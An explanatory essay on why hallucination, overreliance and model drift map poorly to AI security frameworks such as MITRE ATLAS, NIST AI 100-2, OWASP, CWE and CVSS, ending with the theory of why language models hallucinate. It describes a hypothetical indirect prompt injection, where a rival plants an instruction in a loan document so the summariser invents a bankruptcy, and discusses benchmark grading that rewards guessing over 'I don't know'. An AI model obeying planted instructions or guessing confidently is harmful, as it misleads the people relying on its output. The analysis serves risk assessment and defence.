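# Overreliance, hallucination and model drift in AI threat catalogues, and why they are hard to map to security frameworks

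## Threat catalogues, security frameworks and the three failures

A threat catalogue is a structured list of the things that can go wrong with a system. An organisation writes or adopts one so that its risk assessment starts from a fixed list rather than from what participants happen to remember. Catalogues for AI systems usually mix attacks, such as model theft, with unintended failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. Many also include mappings, which are recorded links from an entry in one catalogue to an entry in another. A full table of these links is called a crosswalk.

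Attacks map fairly smoothly to security frameworks, but three failures that need no attacker map badly: hallucination (fluent output that is false or unsupported), overreliance (a person accepting wrong output that they should have checked) and drift (a change during deployment that alters performance). The table below is illustrative and not taken from any organisation's catalogue, but its identifiers are real. Its columns represent three outside frameworks: MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a collection of methods for attacking AI systems; NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US standards agency; and OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026), a ranking of security risks.

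*Illustration: four entries in an imaginary threat catalogue*

| Catalogue entry | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | NISTAML.018, Prompt Injection; NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection | Prompt injection |
| Hallucination and factual inconsistency | (blank) | (blank) | Misinformation (loose) |
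| Overreliance | (blank) | (blank) | Misinformation (loose) |
| Drift | AML.T0031, on eroding model integrity (loose) | (blank) | (blank) |

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into the text that a model reads, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. The top row is simpler than real crosswalks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, links prompt injection to six NIST entries and four ATLAS techniques, all of which concern attacks. The guide places AML.T0031 under data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and under evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that fool the model. A cataloguer who lists AML.T0031 in the drift row matches the result, a model that performs worse, but ignores how it came about.

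### Who uses a catalogue, and why its entries carry outside references

Banks show clearly who uses threat catalogues, because they formally divide the work of controlling risk. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for the financial industry, maintains a public catalogue of generative-AI risks and safeguards. FINOS (2025) presented version 1.0 as something banks could integrate into their "three lines of defence": the business units that run a system, the risk and compliance officers who oversee them, and the internal auditors who check both.

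*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) describes how three groups use the same threat catalogue for different purposes. Auditors use it as a checklist for completeness. Red teams, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, use it to set the scope of their tests. Compliance officers use it to show that the firm looked for the "known and foreseeable risks" that the EU's AI Act expects providers of high-risk systems to identify. Developers also use catalogues, before any audit. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the assessment catalogue of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, is written for both developers and auditors.

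Outside references help people in different roles understand one another. Huwyler describes engineers who talk about adversarial perturbations to board members who want to hear about liability and fines. Vassilev and colleagues list a common language as an aim of their taxonomy. In a MITRE fact sheet (2023), Microsoft, a partner in the project, says ATLAS has become a "Rosetta Stone" for security professionals. The remark is promotional, but a tester who reports AML.T0051 does tell an auditor at another firm exactly which attack to look up.

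A reference also lets an organisation reuse safeguards, which security people call controls. *SAFE-AI Full Report* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) combines ATLAS with NIST standards so that organisations can choose and assess an AI system's controls based on the threats to that system. Without shared references, each firm has to invent its own controls. FINOS argued in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that this duplicates costs and produces assurance that can't be compared across firms. FINOS had a stake in the argument because it was recommending its own libraries as the remedy.

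Mappings are also used to prove coverage. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, and OWASP recommends it for finding gaps in coverage, among other things. This is the use in which a blank cell causes trouble, because an auditor who counts references will take it for an oversight or a missing safeguard. The cataloguer will therefore feel some pressure to fill the cell, and a loose reference is an easy way to do it.

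### What each framework lists

The word "framework" covers several different kinds of list, and much of the difficulty with mapping starts there.

The CIA triad is the oldest and shortest of the security frameworks. It names the three properties that information security protects: confidentiality (only people with permission can read the data), integrity (nobody changes the data or the system without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it). It lists what an organisation can lose, but not how the loss happens. Kiribuchi and colleagues use it this way, to sort the impacts of eleven types of attack under the three headings.

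STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, lists six kinds of threat, whose initials form its name: spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). To use it, a team draws a diagram of its system and asks which of the six could affect each part.

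MITRE ATLAS lists what attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older collection for conventional cyberattacks. The entries come from real attacks and red-team demonstrations. A "tactic" in ATLAS is an attacker's goal, and a "technique" is a method of reaching it. In MITRE's data file for release 2026.07, the descriptions of all 16 tactics begin with "The adversary is".

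The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most critical security risks of applications that use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. OWASP is a non-profit best known for a similar list about websites. Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (an AI system with more freedom to act than is safe) top the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Misinformation is also on the list, and an earlier edition had a separate entry for overreliance, but drift has no entry. Because the list covers risks rather than attackers' moves, it can include at least some failures that involve no attacker.

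NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and give inaccuracy as an example.

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks whatever their origin. It lists activities for organisations to carry out under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Huwyler objects that it lacks an operational taxonomy of threats. Someone mapping threats to the framework can therefore find a reference for almost any failure, but it will be a recommendation to assess the risk, with little description of the risk itself.

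### The failures, with a case of each

**Hallucination** is fluent model output that is false or unsupported; NIST calls it confabulation. FINOS (2026) gives a hypothetical example in version 3 of its catalogue. An AI system summarising a loan application makes up a previous bankruptcy for the applicant, and the bank refuses the loan.

**Factual inconsistency** is output that contradicts its source material, an established fact or the model's other answers. FINOS describes a virtual assistant that gives two customers conflicting but definite answers to a billing question. Each answer may look reasonable until someone compares them. Factual inconsistency overlaps heavily with hallucination, so the two share a row in the table. The bankruptcy, for example, is unsupported, and it also contradicts its source if the application form states that there was none.

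**Overreliance** means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and should have been checked or rejected. The loan officer overrelies on the summary if it is wrong and the officer signs the refusal without opening the application form, which is one click away. If the summary were correct, the same behaviour would not count as overreliance, because the term requires an error as well as a missing check. *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, a Japanese translation of the entry in OWASP's 2025 edition, gives a similar account, in which users trust generated content too much, fail to verify it, and so make the effects of misinformation worse.

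**Drift** is a change during deployment in the data, the task or the model that alters performance. For example, a fraud filter trained on customers who mostly shopped in person can start blocking honest payments when those customers move to buying online, even though the filter hasn't changed. Huwyler uses the word for this kind of decay, in which real-world data move away from what the model learned. The model can also change. FINOS has an entry on suppliers who update a model, or the hidden instructions that steer it, without telling the customer, so that the same question gets a different answer from one week to the next. This also counts as drift, but random variation between two runs of an unchanged model does not, and FINOS covers that variation in a separate entry.

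These failures make up a substantial share of publicly reported AI incidents. Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, logged between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them and unreliable outputs, mostly hallucinations, for 36, or 27%. Drift hardly appeared, which Huwyler attributes to underreporting, since a model that degrades inside a company rarely makes the news. Because the figures come from one author's classification of publicly reported cases, they do not show how often such failures happen.

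### Security, reliability and responsible use

The loan case helps to separate three concerns that a single catalogue tends to mix. The first is security, which Kiribuchi and colleagues define for AI as protecting systems from malicious actions that target their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is reliability, which means that the system does its job correctly and continues to do so over time. The third is responsible use, which means that people use the output properly, including checking it when the decision calls for a check.

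Nobody attacked the lending department. The invented bankruptcy is a failure of reliability, and the unread application form is a failure of responsible use. Access restrictions and filters against malicious prompts could have worked perfectly, and the applicant would still have been refused. If a rival of the applicant had hidden an instruction in a supporting document that made the model report the bankruptcy, the bank would have sent the same letter, but it would have had a security incident. Its investigators would then look for different evidence and fix different things.

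*LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)* cites a real case with no attacker, although it is part of a security list. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a traveller, and the airline lost the legal dispute that followed.

Several organisations already keep the three concerns apart from security. FINOS files hallucination, model versioning and non-deterministic behaviour under "Operational" risks, whereas an older version of its catalogue gave *Prompt injection* the code AIR-SEC-010, with SEC for security. Poretschkin and colleagues have separate dimensions for reliability, for safety and security, and for autonomy and control, which covers how people and the application share the work. Change over time has no dimension of its own. It appears as a risk area called "control of dynamics" in several dimensions, including fairness, transparency and reliability, because drift can make a model unfair or opaque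 as well as inaccurate. OWASP's *General controls* compares two international standards, ISO 42001 for responsible AI management systems and ISO 27001 for information security management systems.

Some catalogue entries cover both attacks and failures that involve no attacker. The "Operational" section of the FINOS catalogue includes an entry on availability that covers runaway costs from both careless use and attacks. Its entry on poorly aligned systems lists malicious text in a company's document store alongside ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge. A cataloguer who maps either entry as a whole will find a good security reference only for the part about attacks.

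### What an empty cell can mean

Some attacks also lack counterparts in the frameworks. Kiribuchi and colleagues found none in NIST AI 100-2 for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning (retraining a model for a harmful purpose), and none in ATLAS for prompt stealing. These gaps are easy to interpret because both frameworks already list attacker actions, so a later release could add the missing ones without becoming a different kind of list.

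When hallucination, overreliance and drift are hard to map to a framework, it is much less obvious what has gone wrong, or whether anything has. The catalogue may be at fault, because the entry lumps several events together or does not belong on a list of threats. Or the frameworks may be too narrow. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) takes this view of ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 and the OWASP lists, saying that each covers "only slices" of the field. Huwyler also criticises ATLAS for largely leaving out failures such as drift, which he thinks often carry the higher operational risk. Cisco and Huwyler each offered a broader taxonomy as a replacement, which is some reason to test their criticism, though not to dismiss it. The scope statement by Vassilev and colleagues suggests a third explanation, that the mapping is correctly left blank because a taxonomy of attacks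 has no entry for something that was not an attack.

A risk officer has to know which of these explains the blank, because the remedies differ. A bad entry needs rewriting, and a narrow framework needs extending or replacing. If the blank is accurate, the officer should leave it and look for a safeguard elsewhere. Filling it in would do harm, because a lending department that files invented bankruptcies under prompt injection will buy a prompt injection filter, which won't stop the model from inventing them.

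## What a security framework requires of an entry

Whether the cell beside invented bankruptcies should stay blank depends on what the frameworks' own entries contain. Take the version of the loan case that was an attack, in which a rival of the applicant hid an instruction in a supporting document. A security analyst could record it in seven fields:

- **Actor:** the rival.
- **Intent** (the harm the actor wants): a refused loan.
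- **Access:** the rival could add a document to the file that the model reads.
- **Technique:** indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in a document rather than in the user's own message.
- **Property violated:** the integrity of the summary.
- **Point in time:** deployment, when the model read the file.
- **Remedy:** safeguards that stop the model from obeying the document, or that catch the result.

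No framework has all seven fields under these names, but each relies on several of them. A failure maps well to a framework only when the fields that framework relies on can be filled in.

### Frameworks built around an attacker

Every tactic in ATLAS has the actor as its grammatical subject and states the actor's intent, while the techniques describe the methods. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in MITRE's 2026.07 release reference a tactic in the older ATT&CK, so most of this structure was not designed specifically for AI. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

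A few technique descriptions open with something other than the adversary. The one on journals and conference papers begins by explaining how much detail AI researchers publish, and mentions only at the end that adversaries can use it. Publishing a paper is not an attack, but ATLAS includes it because an attacker can make use of the paper. Hallucination could be included only on the same basis, that an attacker can make use of it.

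Even Impact, the tactic that seems closest to fitting an ordinary failure, describes an adversary who is trying to damage AI systems or erode confidence in them. A drifting fraud filter also loses its users' confidence, but without an adversary trying to cause that loss. Slow upkeep probably doesn't explain why ordinary failures are left out. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry partners contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

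NIST AI 100-2 has the most detailed fields for intent and access. Vassilev and colleagues recognise that attacks on predictive systems can aim to break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on use. They also list what the attacker must control, which for generative systems can be the training data, the model, the ability to send queries, or "resources", meaning the documents and web pages that the model will read. The rival in the loan case controlled a resource. Another dimension is how much the attacker knows about the system, from everything ("white-box") to almost nothing ("black-box").

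When the fraud filter's customers moved to buying online, they changed the data that reached the filter, but they weren't trying to change its predictions. Their behavior therefore doesn't fit the capability that Vassilev and colleagues call testing data control, which means altering inputs for that purpose. The goal and knowledge fields can't be sensibly filled in either.

NIST AI 100-2 lists Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027) as an integrity violation. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that the entry describes the same attacks as indirect prompt injection, classified by a different objective. Its title could mislead a cataloguer looking for an entry that covers hallucination.

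STRIDE is less detailed, but each of its six categories still describes something that somebody does to a system. A team that applies the categories to a loan summariser will find resemblances. A summary that contradicts the application form by inventing a bankruptcy looks like tampering, although nobody edited anything. An officer who trusts the summary as if it were the application form behaves like a victim of spoofing, although nobody impersonated anyone. Similarly, a drifting fraud filter that blocks honest payments denies customers a service, as a denial-of-service attack would. These resemblances may help people in a workshop notice the failure, but they are poor grounds for recording it under the matching category. The usual protections against tampering, such as access rights and digital signatures, would not correct the invented bankruptcy.

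### Frameworks built around a flaw in a product

Three other security standards look more promising because they start from a flaw rather than an attacker. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

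The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The word "exploit" still implies an attacker. The rules also advise against treating conditions with no security impact as vulnerabilities. Their examples of security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability, or another violation of security policy. AI vulnerabilities can qualify, because the rules forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding on the type of technology alone.

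A vulnerability can get a number before a fix exists, but under the rules, flaws that a supplier could fix independently should get separate numbers. Hallucinations seem hard to count this way, because the model's maker can't fix an invented bankruptcy separately from an invented court case. A single number for "this model sometimes makes things up" would apply to every language model on the market.

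One rule comes close to covering drift. Under this rule, changes over time may create a new vulnerability in a product that has stayed the same, as when faster computers make an old encryption method insecure. The fraud filter also stayed the same while customers' shopping habits changed, but unlike faster computers, those new habits need not help an attacker.

OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, puts model hallucinations outside its policy and asks people to report them through other channels. It also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. A jailbreak has an actor, an intent and a technique, so the absence of an attacker can't be the whole reason for excluding hallucinations. Both concern the behaviour of the model rather than a defect in the software around it. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers usually belong to the frameworks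 and applications that load a model, and minutes of the CVE Board record a similar view in the programme's AI working group. OpenAI and NVIDIA both release models, so they have an interest in keeping them off a public list of flaws. Still, it is much easier to define a patch for an application than for a model.

CWE requires less of an entry. The notes to MITRE's *CWE VIEW* of weaknesses in AI products describe most weaknesses as insecure behaviours, whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data, so an entry does not seem to need an actor. The view contains 17 weaknesses, four of them specific to AI, and hallucination could plausibly fit under two of those four.

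CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, is the more obvious candidate by title. It covers a product that uses a generative model but does not adequately check that the output complies with the product's security, content or privacy policy. The weakness is the missing check, which might have caught false output among other problems. A loan tool could have this weakness if the bank's content policy required accurate summaries. But the specific harm MITRE lists in *CWE-1426* is output that triggers unauthorised code or commands, and the tests it recommends are prompt injections and other attacks. MITRE also discourages people from assigning the entry to real vulnerabilities and warns that they may wrongly use it for other output problems.

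Some people assign the entry anyway. GCVE's record *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, in a public vulnerability database, lists three CVEs that cite it. The latest concerns an attacker who bypasses a security feature in the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* distinguishes improper output handling, which concerns what happens to output before it passes to other software, from overreliance, which concerns depending on the output's accuracy.

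CWE-1434 is closer to hallucination itself. It concerns a model whose settings produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". MITRE's *CWE-1434* lists hallucinations among the results, and MITRE allows people to assign the entry to real vulnerabilities. In the worked example, a coding assistant's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is 1.5 instead of the default of 1, which makes the assistant more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the risk, but MITRE adds that some remains even at very low settings. The entry therefore covers only the extra hallucinations that a bad setting causes. When MITRE published it in 2025, it knew of no clear example among the CVE records.

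CWE-1434 also covers a small part of drift, because it lists an update that changes the model's behaviour without thorough re-evaluation as one way the weakness can arise. That includes the supplier's silent update, but not the drift caused by customers starting to shop online.

CVSS shows what happens when somebody forces a score onto a failure without an attacker. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw whose effects stay inside the affected component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

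Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored as 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other letters stand for where the attacker is, how hard the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part.

Suppose a risk officer scores the invented bankruptcy as a high loss of integrity (0.56) with no other loss, which gives an impact of about 3.6. The officer must then say whether the attacker works over a network, from an adjacent network, locally or with physical access, and "no attacker" is not an option. If the officer chooses the values that make an attack easiest for the attacker's position, the difficulty and the privileges, and says that a user has to take part, exploitability comes to about 2.8. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5, a "medium" severity.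 More than two fifths of that total comes from exploitability, which measures how easily an attacker could carry out an attack, even though this case involved no attacker.

CVSS lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5 because the attack needs a user to take part, which the formula counts as an obstacle to the attacker. A loan officer who signs every refusal without opening the form is no obstacle, so the score is reduced for a safeguard that overreliance has removed.

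### The four entries, field by field

The table below applies the seven fields to the four rows of the opening illustration. "Filled" means that the field has a definite answer, "disputed" means that the answer depends on how one reads the field, and "empty" means that there is nothing to record. The cells describe each failure as it ordinarily occurs, without an attacker.

*Illustration: what each entry offers a security framework*

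| Field | Prompt injection | Hallucination | Overreliance | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Filled: the attacker | Empty | Disputed: a user, who is not hostile | Disputed: customers or a supplier, who are not hostile |
| Intent | Filled: the attacker's goal | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Access | Filled: the prompt, or a document the model reads | Empty | Empty: the user needs no access beyond the job | Empty |
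| Technique | Filled: planted instructions | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Property violated | Filled: often integrity | Disputed: integrity | Disputed: integrity | Disputed: integrity |
| Point in time | Filled: deployment | Filled: when the model answers | Filled: when the user accepts the answer | Disputed: it may build up over months |
| Remedy | Disputed: partial safeguards | Disputed: partial safeguards | Disputed: changes to people's work as well as to the product | Disputed: retraining works until the next change |

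The intent, access and technique fields are empty for overreliance, hallucination and model drift, and rewriting the catalogue entries will not fill them. ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 are based on these fields, which is a good reason to treat the blanks as accurate.

The remedy row should carry limited weight, because a threat can belong on a security list without having a complete fix. People sometimes say that hallucination doesn't belong on one because nobody can patch it, but prompt injection has no complete patch either. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, the record for the weakness behind prompt injection, recommends separate components that monitor the output, fine-tuning the model to handle dangerous inputs better, and retesting with each new model. Vassilev and colleagues concede that many defences against attacks on machine learning are used because they appear to work, without the kind of proof that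 cryptographers can offer, so requiring a complete remedy would exclude much of their taxonomy.

### Four kinds of match

A loose reference in a crosswalk may still record something true, but readers need to know what. There are four possibilities.

A **match by cause** links two entries that describe the same event with the same origin. Prompt injection and AML.T0051 match by cause. So do CWE-1434 and the narrow case of hallucinations caused by setting the temperature too high.

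A **match by attack variant** applies only when an attacker causes or exploits the failure. Drift matches AML.T0020, Poison Training Data, if fraudsters make misleading payments and the bank retrains its fraud filter on them, but not if honest customers change their habits.

A **match by consequence** means that only the resulting harm is the same. This is the link between drift and AML.T0031 in the opening table.

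A **match by control** links a failure to a safeguard that reduces it, whatever caused the failure. Drift and prompt injection are different kinds of event, but they can share a safeguard. GCVE's record recommends retesting after every model update to protect against prompt injection, and the same test can reveal a supplier's unannounced change to the model if the bank includes ordinary questions in it.

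Crosswalks commonly record all of these as the same kind of link. Kiribuchi and colleagues connect evasion to three ATLAS techniques: the attack itself (evading the model), a preparation for it (crafting adversarial data) and its result (eroding the model's integrity). Their table has no column to distinguish these roles. This does little harm because all three techniques belong to the same attack, and a reader who follows any of them will find relevant defences.

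The same habit is misleading for drift. The ATLAS column in the opening table has references in two of its four rows, so counting references gives 50% coverage. Only the prompt injection reference matches the threat's cause, so coverage by cause is 25%. A team that follows the drift reference may set up checks for malicious data. Honest payments will pass these checks, and the filter will keep blocking those payments while the register lists drift as covered.

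Coverage tables for whole frameworks have a similar weakness. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* rates ATLAS and other frameworks "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven dimensions, and rates Cisco's own framework "Yes" on all seven. A reader can't tell from a "Partial" whether a framework describes a few risks exactly or describes many only by their results.

A mapping should include more than matches by cause, since a match by control may be the most useful thing a bank can learn about drift. Adding a column that names the kind of match takes little work and keeps the information. NIST's guide to mapping between standards, NIST IR 8477 (2024), already separates a plain crosswalk, which records only that a relationship exists, from mappings that specify what the relationship is.

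### Does integrity already cover wrong output?

A serious objection to leaving any of these cells blank is that hallucination is a security failure whether or not there is an attacker. Integrity is one of the three properties that security exists to protect, and a summary containing an invented bankruptcy lacks integrity in any ordinary sense of the word. MITRE's CWE-1434 gives this objection some support, because it lists inaccurate, misleading or nonsensical output under Integrity.

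The objection depends on which of two official definitions of integrity one uses. US federal law has the narrower one, guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", which is also the meaning used in the description of the CIA triad above. ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for the family of standards that includes ISO 27001, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", so information can lose its integrity without anyone altering it.

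If integrity means protection from unauthorised alteration, the invented bankruptcy does not violate it, because nobody tampered with the application form or the model the bank installed. The officer who signs the refusal is authorised to do so. Customers who change their shopping habits alter neither the filter nor its data. Only the supplier's silent update is debatable. The supplier had permission to change its own model, but the bank never agreed to the change, so whether it counts as unauthorised depends on the contract.

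If integrity means correctness, most of these answers change. The inaccurate summary violates integrity, and so does a filter that labels honest payments as fraud. Overreliance is a less clear case, because the error existed before the officer saw it, but the unjustified refusal then adds wrong information to the bank's records. Even a good fraud filter makes some mistakes, so under this definition it would always violate integrity unless the bank decided how many errors to accept. The word "unacceptably" in CWE-1434 also implies such a threshold, and leaves whoever runs the system to set it.

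Vassilev and colleagues combine elements of both meanings. They define an integrity violation in predictive systems as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the results the attacker wants. Poor performance alone isn't sufficient, so the broad definition of integrity can't justify linking hallucination to their integrity violations, even though the headings use the same word.

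The objection therefore holds for the CIA triad but not for the attack taxonomies. A bank that uses ISO's definition of integrity can correctly write "integrity" beside hallucination in a CIA column. It should still leave the ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2 columns blank, because the fields for intent, access and technique would still be empty under a broader definition of integrity.

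## Hallucination and factual inconsistency: wrong output without tampering

The technique field is empty for hallucination because a language model can produce false statements without outside interference. Ordinary training is enough to cause them, even if the training text contains no errors.

### From next-token training to a wrong birthday

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model processes a huge body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the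 average penalty, and repeats this across the whole text.

The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. This hardly matters for well-known facts. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents with the same date, so the model gets the lowest penalty by putting nearly all the probability on that date. A private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. The model has learned from other people's birthdays that a day and a month follow the words "was born on", so it spreads the probability over many dates, and whichever one it outputs reads as well as the correct one.

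In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Rare facts are only one cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1, probably because the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spells the word and counts correctly. A better model can remove this kind of error, but it can't recover a birthday that its training text never contained. Kalai and colleagues also list mistakes copied from the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems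 that no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

### The bound on generation errors

Their central argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is to sort the pile. Any language model can do it if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

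err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof is short. The model can missort a statement in two ways:

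- **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so accepting one adds that much to the sorting mistakes. But the model accepts only what it generates with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** If a large share of the training text falls below the threshold, then a similar share of the model's output must fall there too, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

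Adding the two cases gives the bound. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 20% of birthday claims will therefore generate a wrong birthday at least 39% of the time.

A model could escape the bound by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits its training text very poorly. Pretraining pushes the calibration gap δ towards zero, because while a gap remains, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the penalty. So these errors come from a model that fits its training text well, as its makers intended.

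Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that are larger for smaller samples, so the guaranteed minimum in this example is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

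These results depend on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala, and points out that this version has no notion of truth beyond the source documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this difficulty by assuming that the training text is free of errors. Because real training text contains errors, they expect real error rates to be higher.

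### Why grading keeps the guesses

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful and reduce false answers. The bound no longer guarantees errors at this stage, because the later training may make the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common claim, because a program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. They attribute its persistence largely to how developers grade their models.

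Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better. Guessing would still be better at 5%. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the 60% guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining is better.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Under this formula, a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, but they print 2.

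"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Such grading rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Measuring how much of today's hallucination this causes would require an experiment that trains otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and putting much of the blame on the field's shared leaderboards is fairly convenient for a model maker, but it remains true that a guess can earn points where "I don't know" earns none.

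### Three kinds of wrong output and how to measure them

**Errors of fact** are claims that are false about the world. To find them, a tester needs an answer key or a grader who can look things up. The tester also has to decide whether to count incorrect claims or responses that contain errors. The news site Aigazine reports figures from the system card for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.) In those figures, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The second figure can be higher because a response contains several claims. If errors were independent, about seven claims per response would account for the difference. A bank that took 0.8% as the share of loan summaries with errors would greatly underestimate how many were faulty.

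**Errors against a supplied source** contradict a document that the model was given, or add something that isn't in it. The invented bankruptcy is one example. A tester can catch it by checking the output against the application form, without knowing anything else about the applicant. Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, runs a public leaderboard that tests for these errors. It gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarise, and its detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, with anything below 0.5 counted as a hallucination. The method is practical to repeat for many models, but the detector's mistakes affect the ranking, and a summary can agree with an article that is itself wrong.

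**Contradictions between answers** show up when a tester asks the same question several times, or in different words, and compares the results, which requires no answer key or source. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so at least two must be wrong. But a model can pass this test by repeating the same false date every time. Repeated questions would also expose the conflict when the virtual assistant gives two customers different answers about a bill, but somebody would still have to check the billing rules to learn which answer was right.

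A catalogue entry that covers all three should specify which one is meant in a given system, because a low score on one test gives little information about the others.

### Error rates of 2026 models

*AA-Omniscience*, a test by the independent AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual errors. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An AI system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and does neither for abstentions.

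When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the first version of the test. This large improvement in under a year makes older error rates a poor guide to current models.

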